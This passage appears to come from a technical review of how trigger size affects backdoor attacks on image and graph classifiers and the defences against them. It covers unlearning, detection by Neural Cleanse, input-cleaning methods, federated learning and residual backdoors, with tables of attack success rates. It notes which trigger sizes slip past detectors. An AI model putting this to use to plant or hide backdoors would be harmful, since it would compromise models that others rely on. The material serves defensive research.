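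The paper concludes that random wrong labels cause the most forgetting possible for a given set of clean images. But according to the equation, even the largest label errors leave the backdoor intact if clean and triggered images don't overlap. The equation also doesn't fully explain why training on correct labels in the recovery step doesn't revive the backdoor. The paper attributes this to the small overlap between clean and triggered images, but the first step needs that same overlap to disrupt the backdoor, and label errors are large in both steps. The labels may matter more, because correctly labelled frogs can teach the network that a triggered frog is a frog, but nothing in the recovery data teaches it to call one an aeroplane.

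### When clean training does remove a backdoor

Training on clean data can remove a backdoor if the model still has much to learn. According to *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), fine-tuning the whole model removed backdoors within a few passes over the data when users adapted a pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into features, to their own task. Ordinary fine-tuning was less reliable in the paper's transfer learning setting. The model starts a new task with large errors in predicting labels, which may help explain the success with encoders.

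*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested models whose owners regularly update them on changing data. The researchers rotated handwritten digits by a further 4 degrees before each update and gradually shifted the colours of CIFAR-10 images. The backdoors started with an attack success rate of at least 99% and faded as the updates continued, while clean accuracy held steady. Each change in the data creates new label errors, so the fading also fits the kernel analysis.

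They also proved that if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction, enough clean fine-tuning brings the model as close as desired to a clean one. The linear model with a black corner doesn't meet this condition because changing the weights under the trigger has no effect on the clean loss, so fine-tuning doesn't return them to their original values. Weight decay would add the missing curvature, and the backdoor would then fade at the same rate for every trigger size.

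Some direct evidence supports the role of overlap. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) found that backdoors in language models survived fine-tuning better when their trigger words were less similar to words in the fine-tuning data. If the same holds for images, a backdoor triggered by a white square would fade faster when the clean images often have white patches in the same place.

A large trigger could plausibly make blind removal harder by reducing the overlap in a way that the linear model does not capture, but the available measurements don't support this. If the trigger activated the network so strongly that the rest of the image hardly mattered, the gradients for triggered images might have little in common with those for clean ones. Clean training would then affect the backdoor less.

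Zhang, Cheng and colleagues proved in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor survives clean training unchanged if its gradient is perpendicular to the change in the weights. This is the kernel's case of zero overlap. They then measured the angle between the average gradients for clean and triggered images in CIFAR-10 networks, and tested several defences. The table gives results for five of the 13 attacks.

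| Attack | Angle | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after NAD | ASR after SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, small patch | 79° | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Lira, faint noise | 73° | 60.4% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Blend, whole image | 73° | 5.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Reflection, whole image | 61° | 99.9% | 99.0% | 27.0% |
| Composite, combined normal features | 43° | 91.3% | 93.9% | 52.4% |

BadNets was the easiest to remove and Composite the hardest, the opposite of what would happen if overlap decided the outcome. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor at a wide angle uses a more separate part of the network, which pruning and unlearning can isolate. The angle doesn't reliably predict removal either, since NAD removed WaNet, which warps the image, at 65° but failed completely against Lira at 73°. Larger triggers also didn't have wider angles in these results. The four small-patch attacks averaged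 75°, wider than any whole-image attack in the table.

Zhang and colleagues also lowered the network's confidence in the attacker's label by training it with softer labels. For a patch trigger, this reduced the angle from 79° to 66°. The ASR after NAD rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, and the ASR after fine-pruning rose from 3.7% to 13.8%. These results suggest that if a larger trigger made the network more confident, both methods would remove the backdoor more easily, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues claimed. But trigger size was not one of the six factors that Zhang and colleagues varied.

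### Repairing the same models with and without the trigger

Wang and colleagues tested how much knowing the trigger helps. They fine-tuned six models, including the traffic-sign model described earlier, in three ways: on clean images alone, with the recovered trigger added to some images, and with the attacker's original trigger added instead. For most models, they used 10% of the original training data. The last column compares the sizes of the recovered and original triggers, measured by the sum of the values in each trigger's mask.

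| Model and attack | ASR before | Clean images only | With recovered trigger | With original trigger | Recovered size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 75% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 92% |
| YouTube Face, BadNets | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% | 0% | 91% |
| Public figures, BadNets | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 30% |
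| Faces, TrojanNN square | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% | 0% | 9% |
| Faces, TrojanNN watermark | 97.60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |

For the BadNets models, lowering ASR depended almost entirely on the trigger. Training on clean images lowered ASR by less than seven percentage points, while training with recovered triggers brought it below 7%. The clean images still changed the networks. In the traffic-sign model, they lowered accuracy by 4.5 points but ASR by only 1.7. The weights had evidently moved in directions that had little effect on the response to the trigger, as expected if the overlap were small.

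Clean images alone disabled most of one TrojanNN backdoor and all of the other, even though these triggers covered 7% of the image, compared with about 1% to 2% for the BadNets triggers. The larger triggers were therefore easier to remove without knowing what they were, but the attacks differ too much for this to count as evidence about size. Wang and colleagues suggest that TrojanNN depends on a few specially adjusted neurons, which clean images can reset, while BadNets changes every layer.

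Label error is another possible explanation. Before the repair, the TrojanNN models classified only about 71% of clean test images correctly, compared with 96% to 99% for the BadNets models. The TrojanNN models had more to learn from clean images, and their accuracy rose to 79.5% after the repair. If their errors on the fine-tuning images were also large, the kernel analysis would predict more forgetting.

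### When the recovered trigger is incomplete

In the linear model, a defender who unlearns a recovered pattern changes only the weights under that pattern. If the recovered pattern matched just nine of a 7x7 trigger's 49 pixels, unlearning it completely would remove only 18% of S. A larger trigger could therefore be harder to unlearn when the defender has to reconstruct it. Large triggers can also make the reconstruction fail altogether.

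Real networks can generalise better than this. In the public-figures model, the recovered trigger was less than a third the size of the original, but training on it cut the original's ASR from 97% to 6%. For the two TrojanNN models, the recovered triggers were even smaller and in a different part of the image. Training on them also worked, but this is weaker evidence because training on clean images alone worked almost as well.

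Unlearning does not always generalise to the same trigger in another position. Wang and colleagues planted nine identical white 4x4 squares in one traffic-sign model, each in a different position and all with the same target label. One round of recovery and unlearning found and removed only one of them. After three rounds, ASR was below 5% for all nine. The linear model would also predict that unlearning one square does not automatically remove others that don't overlap it.

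*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the others. The experiment generated alternative triggers from backdoored CIFAR-10 models, then fine-tuned the models on images containing those triggers, with the true labels. For BadNets, WaNet and Blend, the attack success rate stayed above 95%, even for the alternative triggers used in the training. So even with a pattern that activates the backdoor, fine-tuning may not remove it.

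### Where knowing the trigger helps

Hsieh and colleagues also tested a removal method that runs a few hundred images through the network, records the average activations, and uses them to rescale the weights in the later layers. They tested it both with clean images and with images to which the defender had added the trigger.

On CIFAR-10, this edit alone reduced ASR to 0% in all four networks when the trigger was known and to at most about 6% when it was not. But it also made the networks almost unable to recognise birds, the target class. A second step therefore fine-tunes the network to repair the damage, and knowing the trigger mattered much more in this step.

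| Network | ASR after repair, trigger known | ASR after repair, trigger unknown |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4.4% | 92.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| ResNet18 | 9.8% | 23.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 6.8% | 1.7% |

The repair trains on both clean and triggered images when the trigger is known, but only on clean images when it is not. In VGG16, repairing with only clean images brought back almost the whole backdoor while the network relearned the target class. EfficientNetV2-S is the exception, but its accuracy was only 49% before removal and about 31% after either repair, so its low attack success rate may be partly due to damage to the network.

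## Do other defences and other kinds of data show the same size effect?

The effect of trigger size varies across other defences. A detector that looks for unusually small patterns can miss a large trigger, and in some tests large triggers were more likely to survive defences that alter the image before it reaches the model. Other methods worked equally well at every size or worked better on larger triggers. Whether larger triggers made one simple defence more or less effective depended on the trigger's colour.

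### Detecting a backdoor by the size of its trigger

Before defenders can unlearn a backdoor, they have to know that the model has one and which class it targets. BaEraser tests how well each recovered pattern works, whereas Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues) tests how small the pattern is, so a larger trigger directly helps the attacker evade Neural Cleanse.

The test relies on an upper limit. Suppose a 3x3 square makes a model label any image "aeroplane". The smallest pattern with that effect then covers at most nine pixels. The model has no such shortcut for "frog", so a pattern that makes it label every image "frog" usually has to change much more of the image. For each class y, Neural Cleanse searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

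CE(F(x'), y) + λ Σ m

over a set of clean images. Here x' is a clean image with the pattern added, CE is the cross-entropy loss, and Σ m is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the pattern's size. The first term falls as the model assigns more images to class y, and the second falls as the pattern shrinks. Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still change to class y.

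The search gives one size for each class. To find a class with an unusually small pattern, Wang and colleagues calculate

anomaly index = |size - median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between the pattern sizes and their median. The constant 1.4826 scales it to match the standard deviation of a normal distribution. A class is flagged if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

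For example, suppose the patterns for nine clean classes have sizes of 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 90, and the pattern for the attacker's class has a size of 12. The median of all ten is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the index for the attacker's class is 59/10.4, or 5.7. If a larger trigger raised that size from 12 to 55, the median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would fall to 16/10.4, or 1.5, and the test would miss the backdoor.

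In the main tests, with triggers covering about 1% to 7% of the image, the index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for the clean ones. Wang and colleagues then enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign model from 4x4 to 16x16 pixels, or from 1.6% to 25% of the image. The recovered pattern grew too, and once the square was larger than 14x14, the pattern's size was within the range of the clean classes and the index dropped below 2. They also looked for the size limit on two other datasets.

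| Dataset | Number of classes | Largest trigger detected, share of image |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 18% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 19% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the number of classes. They argue that with more classes, it takes a larger pattern to move every image into a clean class, so a larger trigger can still stand out as small. The figures only partly support this, because going from 10 classes to 43 raised the limit by about one percentage point, and the datasets also differ in their images and networks.

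### When the recovered pattern is much smaller than the trigger

The index depends on the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which can be much smaller than the attacker's trigger. In two of the TrojanNN face models, the attacker's trigger covered 7% of the image. The square trigger had a mask size of 3,481, but the search found a working pattern with a size of 311. The watermark trigger had a mask size of 3,598, and the pattern found had a size of 574.

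Part of the reason is that the search penalises size, so it drops any pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. The network may also have learned a slightly different shape or colour from the one the attacker used. But the four BadNets triggers shrank less, and Wang and colleagues think this is because many other patterns can excite the neurons that TrojanNN targets. A backdoor may therefore also respond to a small trigger, so an attacker can't rely on a large trigger alone to avoid detection.

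### Missing a large trigger does not mean failing to remove it

Wang and colleagues tested whether Neural Cleanse could detect larger triggers, but did not report how well unlearning worked on them. Another of their experiments suggests that unlearning might still work. They planted several backdoors in the traffic-sign model, each with its own trigger and target class. Once more than eight of the 43 classes had a backdoor, the outlier test became unreliable because small patterns were no longer unusual, but the search still recovered the triggers. When all 43 classes had a backdoor, unlearning every recovered pattern reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.83%.

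A defender who suspects a large trigger could likewise unlearn the recovered pattern for every class, whether or not the test flags it. This may lower accuracy only slightly. The test had wrongly flagged 23 clean classes in one face-recognition model and one in another, and unlearning their patterns lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the triggers in these experiments were small. For a 16x16 square, the search might find a pattern that flips the model's prediction for every image without resembling the attacker's trigger, and unlearning that pattern might not remove the backdoor.

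### Starting from an image with the trigger

Rah and Cho (2025) reversed the search in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*. Their detector starts with a suspicious image that already contains the trigger, such as a handwritten 9 that the model labels "0". It measures how much the image must change for the model to give it each of the other labels. The image still contains most of a 9, so changing the label back to "9" should take an unusually small change, however large the trigger is.

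They compared this detector with Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits, using a white square in the bottom right corner and 50 tests for each size.

| Trigger | Share of the image covered | Detected by Neural Cleanse | Detected by Rah and Cho's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x1 | 0.1% | 96% | 96% |
| 2x2 | 0.5% | 98% | 98% |
| 3x3 | 1.1% | 98% | 96% |
| 4x4 | 2.0% | 94% | 96% |
| 8x8 | 8.2% | 0% | 98% |
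| 16x16 | 32.7% | 0% | 94% |

Neural Cleanse failed when the trigger covered 8.2% of the image, although Wang and colleagues had detected triggers covering up to 18% on the same dataset. Differences between the experiments might explain this. Rah and Cho poisoned 3% of the training images, compared with 10% to 20% in the earlier experiments, and all of their poisoned images were originally 9s. They also ran the search on images of 9s, whereas Neural Cleanse normally looks for a pattern that works on every class. Their formula for the anomaly index leaves out the constant 1.4826, but this can't explain the lower limit because it would make the index larger and detection easier.

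Their own detector's performance hardly depended on trigger size in this range, but it requires an image that contains the trigger. Neural Cleanse needs only clean images, so a defender can use it before any attack has occurred. The comparison counts only correct detections, not false alarms on clean models. Their detector also works only if the trigger leaves enough of the original picture visible. An opaque trigger covering the whole image would hide that picture completely, so the detector must fail at some size above those tested.

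Rah and Cho's method detects backdoors without removing them. They leave removal to future work.

### Hiding parts of the image

Some defences leave the backdoor in the model and try to remove the trigger from each incoming image. They suit people who use a model through an online service and can't inspect or change its weights.

Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, use a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Their method divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, hides a random 75% of them, and lets the autoencoder fill the gaps. After several rounds, it gives each cell two scores for how likely the cell is to contain part of the trigger:

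- The image-based score compares the original picture with the restored one. The autoencoder can usually guess a missing piece of a frog from the rest of the frog, but it has no reason to recreate a trigger. Cells that look very different after restoration are therefore suspicious.
- The label-based score records whether the model's answer changes. If it often changes when a particular cell is hidden, that cell may contain the trigger.

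The method then refines the scores to favour neighbouring cells, because most triggers are continuous shapes. Finally, it replaces the most suspicious cells with restored ones and passes the repaired image to the model.

Trigger size affects the two scores in opposite ways. The image-based score can miss a single-pixel trigger, because one pixel barely changes how similar two pictures look. Large triggers are a problem for the label-based score, because a random mask rarely hides the whole trigger. We can estimate how often a mask does so on CIFAR-10, where each cell is about 2.3 pixels wide and each mask hides 147 of the 196 cells.

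| Trigger in the corner | Cells it touches | Chance that one random mask hides all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1x1 | 1 | 75% |
| 3x3 | 4 | 31% |
| 5x5 | 9 | 7% |
| 7x7 | 16 | 0.8% |

A trigger may stop working when only part of it is hidden, so success rates can't be read directly from these chances. But the chances do show why this score becomes less informative as triggers grow.

Sun and colleagues observed both effects on CIFAR-10. When a coloured trigger grew from 1x1 to 3x3, the remaining ASR fell from 20.0% to 2.9% with the image-based score alone, but rose from 0.5% to 1.7% with the label-based score alone. With both scores, it was 0.6% for the small trigger and 0.5% for the large one. In a separate test with checkerboard triggers, the label-based version also got worse as the trigger grew, while the full method worked at every size.

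Here the effect of trigger size comes from how the defence searches the image. The model and its backdoor are the same whichever score the defender uses, so the opposite trends can't be due to how deeply the network has learned the trigger.

### The same defence with white and coloured triggers

Sun and colleagues also tested ShrinkPad, a much simpler defence that shrinks the image, places it at a random position and pads it back to its original size. This changes the trigger's size and location, which may stop it working. They used a weak version with 4 pixels of padding and a strong one with 8. The table gives the remaining ASR on CIFAR-10.

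| Version | White, 1x1 | White, 3x3 | Coloured, 1x1 | Coloured, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 42.6% | 3.1% | 51.3% | 70.1% |
| Strong | 87.5% | 3.2% | 64.5% | 88.3% |

Enlarging a white trigger made it much easier to disable, while enlarging a coloured one made it harder. The differences are large and each figure averages 14 runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Results for traffic signs were similar. With the weak version, the ASR for the coloured trigger rose from 57.9% at 1x1 to 87.0% at 3x3, while the ASR for the white trigger fell from 39.8% at 2x2 to 34.4% at 3x3.

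Larger triggers were easier to defend against when they were white squares but harder when the squares were coloured, so testing only one kind would have given a misleading picture of the effect of size. Sun and colleagues do not explain this difference. The triggers were all very small, covering 0.1% to 0.9% of the image. Size and pattern may interact most strongly in that range, as in the experiments on planting backdoors.

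### From 3x3 to 7x7 triggers

A more recent paper, *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), covers the same trigger sizes as Liu and colleagues' comparison. It proposes TRIM, which also cleans images without access to the model's weights. TRIM first uses an existing segmentation model to divide the image into regions, such as an animal, its ear or a patch of background. It then fills in one region at a time from its surroundings and marks the region as suspicious if the classifier's answer changes. Finally, it fills in all the suspicious regions together and runs the classifier on the result.

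They compared TRIM with three other defences on CIFAR-10. ShrinkPad and ZIP transform the image to disable the trigger, while FLARE screens for suspicious inputs. The published averages for the two trigger sizes are not directly comparable, because the 3x3 average includes five attacks and the 7x7 average only three. The next table uses the three attacks tested at both sizes: BadNets, a simulated physical patch, and a label-consistent attack, which poisons images without changing their labels.

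| Defence | Mean ASR, 3x3 | Mean ASR, 7x7 | Mean clean accuracy, 3x3 | Mean clean accuracy, 7x7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 97.0% | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| ShrinkPad | 8.9% | 13.1% | 80.5% | 76.4% |
| ZIP | 39.1% | 63.9% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| FLARE | 13.8% | 7.1% | 70.9% | 45.7% |
| TRIM | 3.1% | 1.1% | 84.8% | 85.5% |

At first sight, this resembles the pattern that Liu and colleagues claimed for BaEraser, because the new method improves with larger triggers while two of the three defences it is compared with get worse. ShrinkPad's ASR rose for all three attacks. ZIP's ASR rose from 5.56% to 39.12% for BadNets and from 23.66% to 71.12% for the physical patch, but fell for the label-consistent attack.

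FLARE improved ASR, but clean accuracy fell by 25 points. The defence may simply have interfered more with every image, a trade-off similar to the one with BaEraser's penalty. For the physical patch, FLARE reduced ASR from 17.89% to 4.90%, but clean accuracy was only 29.60%.

TRIM's improvement did not have this drawback. For BadNets, the ASR fell from 3.30% to 0.55%. The 3x3 result had a standard deviation of 0.41 points over five runs, so the fall is larger than ordinary variation between runs. For the label-consistent attack, the fall from 1.16% to 0.87% was about one standard deviation and could be chance. A larger trigger may be easier to separate from the rest of the picture as its own region, which would fit how TRIM works.

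The models themselves are a reason for caution, because even without a defence, those with 7x7 triggers were nine points less accurate on clean images than those with 3x3 triggers. A small patch should not do that much damage, since the clean accuracy of Liu and colleagues' models on the same dataset varied by less than two points. Something else about the training may have changed along with the trigger. The 7x7 BadNets model's clean accuracy also rose from 82.31% without a defence to 87.20% with TRIM. Filling in parts of clean pictures would not normally improve a classifier by five points, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy do not explain the increase.

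### Limits built into the method

TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the image, because regions that large are more likely to be the main object or the background. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose this limit by experiment. On CIFAR-10, the remaining ASR was about 2% with limits of 20% and 30%. It was 7.5% with a limit of 10%, which can exclude the trigger, and 8.5% with no limit, when the method also altered more of the image's normal content.

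Mask and Restore has a similar restriction. If more than a quarter of the cells score as suspicious, it raises the threshold until no more than a quarter do. A solid square covering a third of the image would exceed both limits. TRIM might still remove the square if the segmentation split it into smaller regions, but Mask and Restore could not replace all of it.

These methods may therefore work better as the trigger grows at first, and then fail abruptly. None of the tests above used a trigger near the limit, since a 7x7 square covers less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. Extrapolating linearly from the 3x3 and 7x7 results would give a misleading prediction for a 16x16 trigger.

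### Removing a backdoor in federated learning

In federated learning, some participants can attack the shared model by sending it poisoned updates. *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) counters this by having each honest participant reconstruct likely triggers from the shared model, add them to its own clean images, keep the true labels, and train on the result. The server then combines everyone's updates. The basic approach is the same as unlearning with a recovered trigger, but the attack may still be going on during the training.

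Zhang and colleagues varied the trigger on handwritten digits from a base size to eight times that size. Each attacker took part in only one round of training.

| Trigger size | ASR without defence | ASR with FLIP | Clean accuracy lost with FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 x base | 1.48% | 0.14% | 0.49 points |
| 2 x base | 94.31% | 0.29% | 0.63 points |
| 4 x base | 96.41% | 0.13% | 1.19 points |
| 6 x base | 97.64% | 0.76% | 0.10 points |
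| 8 x base | 97.85% | 0.45% | 0.63 points |

The smallest trigger barely worked even without a defence, so its results can't be used to measure removal. FLIP reduced the ASR of the other triggers to less than 1%, with no consistent trend by size in ASR or accuracy. With BaEraser, the ASR on the same dataset was also close to zero at all three sizes.

But this was an easy test, since eight of the nine rival defences also reduced ASR to below 0.5% in the main comparison, which used the same kind of attack on digits. When almost every defence succeeds, a moderate effect of trigger size would not be visible. The attack was much harder to stop when the attackers took part in every round. FLIP then left an ASR of 1.93% on digits, 17.65% on Fashion-MNIST and 22.90% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues did not vary trigger size in those tests, where an effect would have been easier to see.

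They also derived a condition for the defence to work in a simplified setting, with a one-layer model, one honest participant and one attacker. If ε is the difference between the recovered trigger and the real one, the condition is

‖ε‖∞ ≤ α

The left side is the largest error at any single pixel, and α is a limit that depends on the data, the model and the trigger. If the condition holds, the model's loss on triggered images is at least as high with the defence as without it.

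The condition applies to the error at the worst pixel, so a recovered pattern that is slightly wrong everywhere could satisfy it for a trigger of any size. A pattern that misses one white pixel on a black background has the largest possible error at that pixel, whether the trigger covers nine pixels or 49. Larger triggers have more pixels for the search to miss, so they could fail the condition more often. Unlearning could still work in those cases, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Wang and colleagues' recovered triggers often worked well with many pixels missing.

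### Graphs

Graph networks take linked points as input, such as the atoms in a molecule or the members of a social network. The trigger can be a small group of points with particular connections, so its size is a share of the graph's points instead of an area.

GraphNAD, the method in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, adapts neural attention distillation (NAD) to graphs. The backdoored model learns to match both the teacher's attention in each layer and the relations between layers. GraphNAD reduced ASR to below 5% using 3% of the clean test data. The paper also varied trigger size, among other settings, and reports that the method remained effective.

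This is only weak evidence against Liu and colleagues' view that larger triggers are harder for NAD to remove, because a method can be effective overall and still do somewhat worse as triggers grow. The comparison is also indirect, since graph networks combine information from neighbouring points instead of scanning an image with filters.

*No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GCleaner, which is closer to BaEraser because it first recovers a trigger. GCleaner uses an explanation tool to find the points in a graph that matter least for the model's answer and replaces them with a candidate trigger. It then adjusts the candidate until very different graphs produce almost the same internal representation, a sign that the trigger is overriding everything else. Finally, it uses a fine-tuned teacher model to guide the model to forget the candidate. With 1% of the clean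 data, this reduced ASR to about 10%.

This kind of recovery could become harder with large triggers for a reason that doesn't apply to small image patches. A candidate trigger covering 5% of a graph can replace only unimportant points, but one covering half the graph will probably also replace points that the model's normal answer depends on. That would change the graph's representation even if the candidate had nothing to do with the backdoor, making a real trigger harder to recognise.

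### Results by method

The experiments differ in their data, models and attacks, so the table compares trigger sizes only within each row. "Better" means the defence detected more backdoors or left a lower ASR as the trigger grew.

| Method | Data | Range of trigger sizes | Effect of a larger trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, detection | Traffic signs | 1.6% to 25% of the image | Worse, fails above 19% |
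| Neural Cleanse, as tested by Rah and Cho | Digits | 0.1% to 33% | Worse, fails at 8% |
| Rah and Cho's detector | Digits | 0.1% to 33% | Little change |
| Mask and Restore, image-based score | CIFAR-10, coloured trigger | 1x1 to 3x3 | Better |
| Mask and Restore, label-based score | CIFAR-10, coloured trigger | 1x1 to 3x3 | Slightly worse |
| Mask and Restore, both scores | CIFAR-10, coloured trigger | 1x1 to 3x3 | Little change |
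| ShrinkPad, as tested by Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1x1 to 3x3 | Better for white triggers, worse for coloured ones |
| ShrinkPad, as tested by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | CIFAR-10 | 3x3 to 7x7 | Worse |
| ZIP | CIFAR-10 | 3x3 to 7x7 | Worse for two of three attacks |
| FLARE | CIFAR-10 | 3x3 to 7x7 | Better, but with much lower clean accuracy |
| TRIM | CIFAR-10 | 3x3 to 7x7 | Better |
| FLIP | Digits, federated | 2 to 8 times the base size | Little change |

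## Does a low attack success rate mean that the backdoor is gone?

A low attack success rate (ASR) does not mean that the backdoor is gone. ASR measures only how often one pattern produces one label, so it can fall to zero while much of the backdoor remains in the network. In several experiments, after the backdoor had apparently been removed, a few more poisoned images restored it, a different pattern produced the attacker's label, or the original trigger began to produce another wrong label. None of these experiments varied trigger size.

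A backdoor is residual if the trigger has stopped working but part of what the network learned from the poisoned images is still in its weights or activations. By contrast, if a 7x7 trigger still succeeds on 30% of images after fine-tuning, the removal has failed, and ASR is enough to show it. Liu and colleagues measured only how often the trigger still worked, so even if their claim about rival defences were right, it would not show that larger triggers leave a larger residual backdoor.

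### Retraining on a few poisoned images

One way to look for a residual backdoor is to test how easily the network relearns it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed backdoors from image networks, then briefly fine-tuned the repaired networks on a handful of poisoned images mixed with clean ones. They report that the same training did little to implant the backdoor in clean networks, as expected with so few poisoned images. If ASR rises sharply in a repaired network, that network probably still had most of what the backdoor needs, such as features that detect the trigger.

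The table gives their average results for ten attacks on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | How it works | ASR after removal | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | Reconstructs the trigger and unlearns it | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Deletes suspicious neurons | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | Deletes suspicious neurons | 27.2% | 53.0% |
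| SAU | Trains on adversarially altered images | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | Uses reconstructed triggers to aim for deeper removal | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU, the paper's own method | Trains on adversarially altered images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Unlearning with the real trigger | Trains on triggered images with true labels | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Zhu and colleagues write that retraining pushes ASR above 80% in most cases. With the five existing defences, this holds on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, where ASR ended above 80% in 33 of 50 tests, but not on CIFAR-10 (16 of 50) or traffic signs (12 of 45). In five of the 16 CIFAR-10 cases, the defence had already failed, with ASR above 70% before retraining.

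A fairer count includes only the 31 CIFAR-10 cases in which the defence had brought ASR down to 10% or less. Retraining raised ASR above 50% in 16 of these and above 80% in eight, so a low ASR was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor would return. Results also seem to vary a lot between runs. For example, BTI-DBF left an ASR of 5.6% against the Blend attack in one of the paper's tables and 82.6% in another.

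The backdoor returned least after unlearning with the real trigger. When the network was retrained with a few poisoned images, ASR stayed below 3% for eight of the ten attacks. The exceptions were the Reflection attack (70.8%) and ISSBA, which adds different noise to each image (26.1%). But this test may overstate how completely unlearning removed the backdoor. Unlearning had just trained the network to ignore the trigger, by pairing it with the true label, so the few poisoned images had to reverse that training, which they wouldn't have to do in a clean network.

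BI-BAU came close to this result without using the trigger. It looks for small changes to clean images that make the backdoored network misclassify them, then trains the network on the altered images with their true labels. Clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. Zhu and colleagues also used different settings for different attacks, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack.

The experiments kept each attack's trigger at its standard size, so they did not test the effect of size directly. Comparing the small BadNets patch with the whole-image Blend trigger does not show the effect of size either. After retraining, the attack success rate was higher for Blend with three of the five existing defences and higher for BadNets with the other two. The retraining also used more poisoned images for BadNets than for Blend.

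### Comparing the neurons

Zhu and colleagues also looked inside the repaired networks, using an existing measure called the backdoor existence coefficient. The calculation starts with the neurons that the trigger affects most in the backdoored network. It then compares how these neurons respond to triggered images in the backdoored, repaired and clean networks. For each layer, the coefficient is

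(S_repaired - S_clean) / (1 - S_clean)

Here S_repaired and S_clean measure how similar the repaired and clean networks' responses, respectively, are to the backdoored network's. If S_repaired is 0.6 and S_clean is 0.2, the result is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, so the repaired network is halfway between the clean and backdoored networks. The final score is the average of this result over the last ten convolutional layers, rescaled so that a clean network scores 0.12 and an unrepaired one 0.88.

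The next table sets these scores beside the results of the retraining test for two attacks.

| Defence | Score, BadNets | ASR after retraining, BadNets | Score, WaNet | ASR after retraining, WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.62 | 3.6% | 0.58 | 6.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.16 | 88.6% | 0.22 | 97.7% |
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.9% | 0.18 | 96.1% |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.6% | 0.18 | 12.8% |

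The two tests gave opposite results. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the neurons still responded much as they did in the backdoored network, but retraining hardly revived the backdoor. After BTI-DBF and SAU, the neurons looked almost clean, but retraining on a few poisoned images restored the backdoor almost completely. Pruning may disconnect the neurons that respond to the trigger from the attacker's label while leaving most of them unchanged. A larger trigger could likewise leave more activity in the neurons without making the backdoor easier to revive, so any claim about residual backdoors needs to be reported with the test used.

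### Deleting the trigger's direction

If the trigger's signal survives inside the network, a defender might try to delete it directly. Yu tested this on CIFAR-10 and gave the defence the network's features for the same images with and without the trigger, an advantage that a real defender would rarely have. These features are the 512 numbers that ResNet18 passes to its final layer. The difference between an image's two sets of features shows how the trigger shifts them.

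Yu calculated the main directions of this shift and subtracted the part of the features that lay along them (projection), without changing the weights. Out of 54 combinations of strength and number of directions, removing one direction completely worked best for every attack, and it lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 points. This worked fairly well for BadNets but left the other three attacks with a high ASR.

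| Attack | ASR after projection | Average logit gap | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 5x5 patch | 13.9% | -0.67 | 85.8% |
| WaNet, slight warping | 68.3% | +0.11 | 32.5% |
| Blended, faint whole-image pattern | 88.8% | +0.44 | 11.8% |
| SIG, faint whole-image waves | 94.1% | +0.75 | 6.0% |

The projection had not missed the trigger's direction. For every attack, that direction was almost parallel to the weights that the final layer uses to recognise the target class, with a cosine between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. Yu explains the failures through the scores, or logits, that the final layer gives to each class:

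logit gap = m - (d_t + d_o)

The margin m is the target class's lead over the next-highest class before projection. The projection lowers the target's score by d_t and raises the best other score by d_o, so the prediction changes only if d_t + d_o is greater than m.

Suppose an image of a frog with the trigger scores 12 for "aeroplane" and 4 for "frog", the next-highest class, so the margin is 8. If projection lowers "aeroplane" by 5 and raises "frog" by 1, the margin falls to 8 - (5 + 1) = 2. The trigger has lost much of its effect, but the network still classifies the image as "aeroplane", by 7 to 5. If projection instead lowers "aeroplane" by 8 and still raises "frog" by 1, the margin falls to 8 - (8 + 1) = -1, and the network classifies the image as "frog", by 5 to 4.

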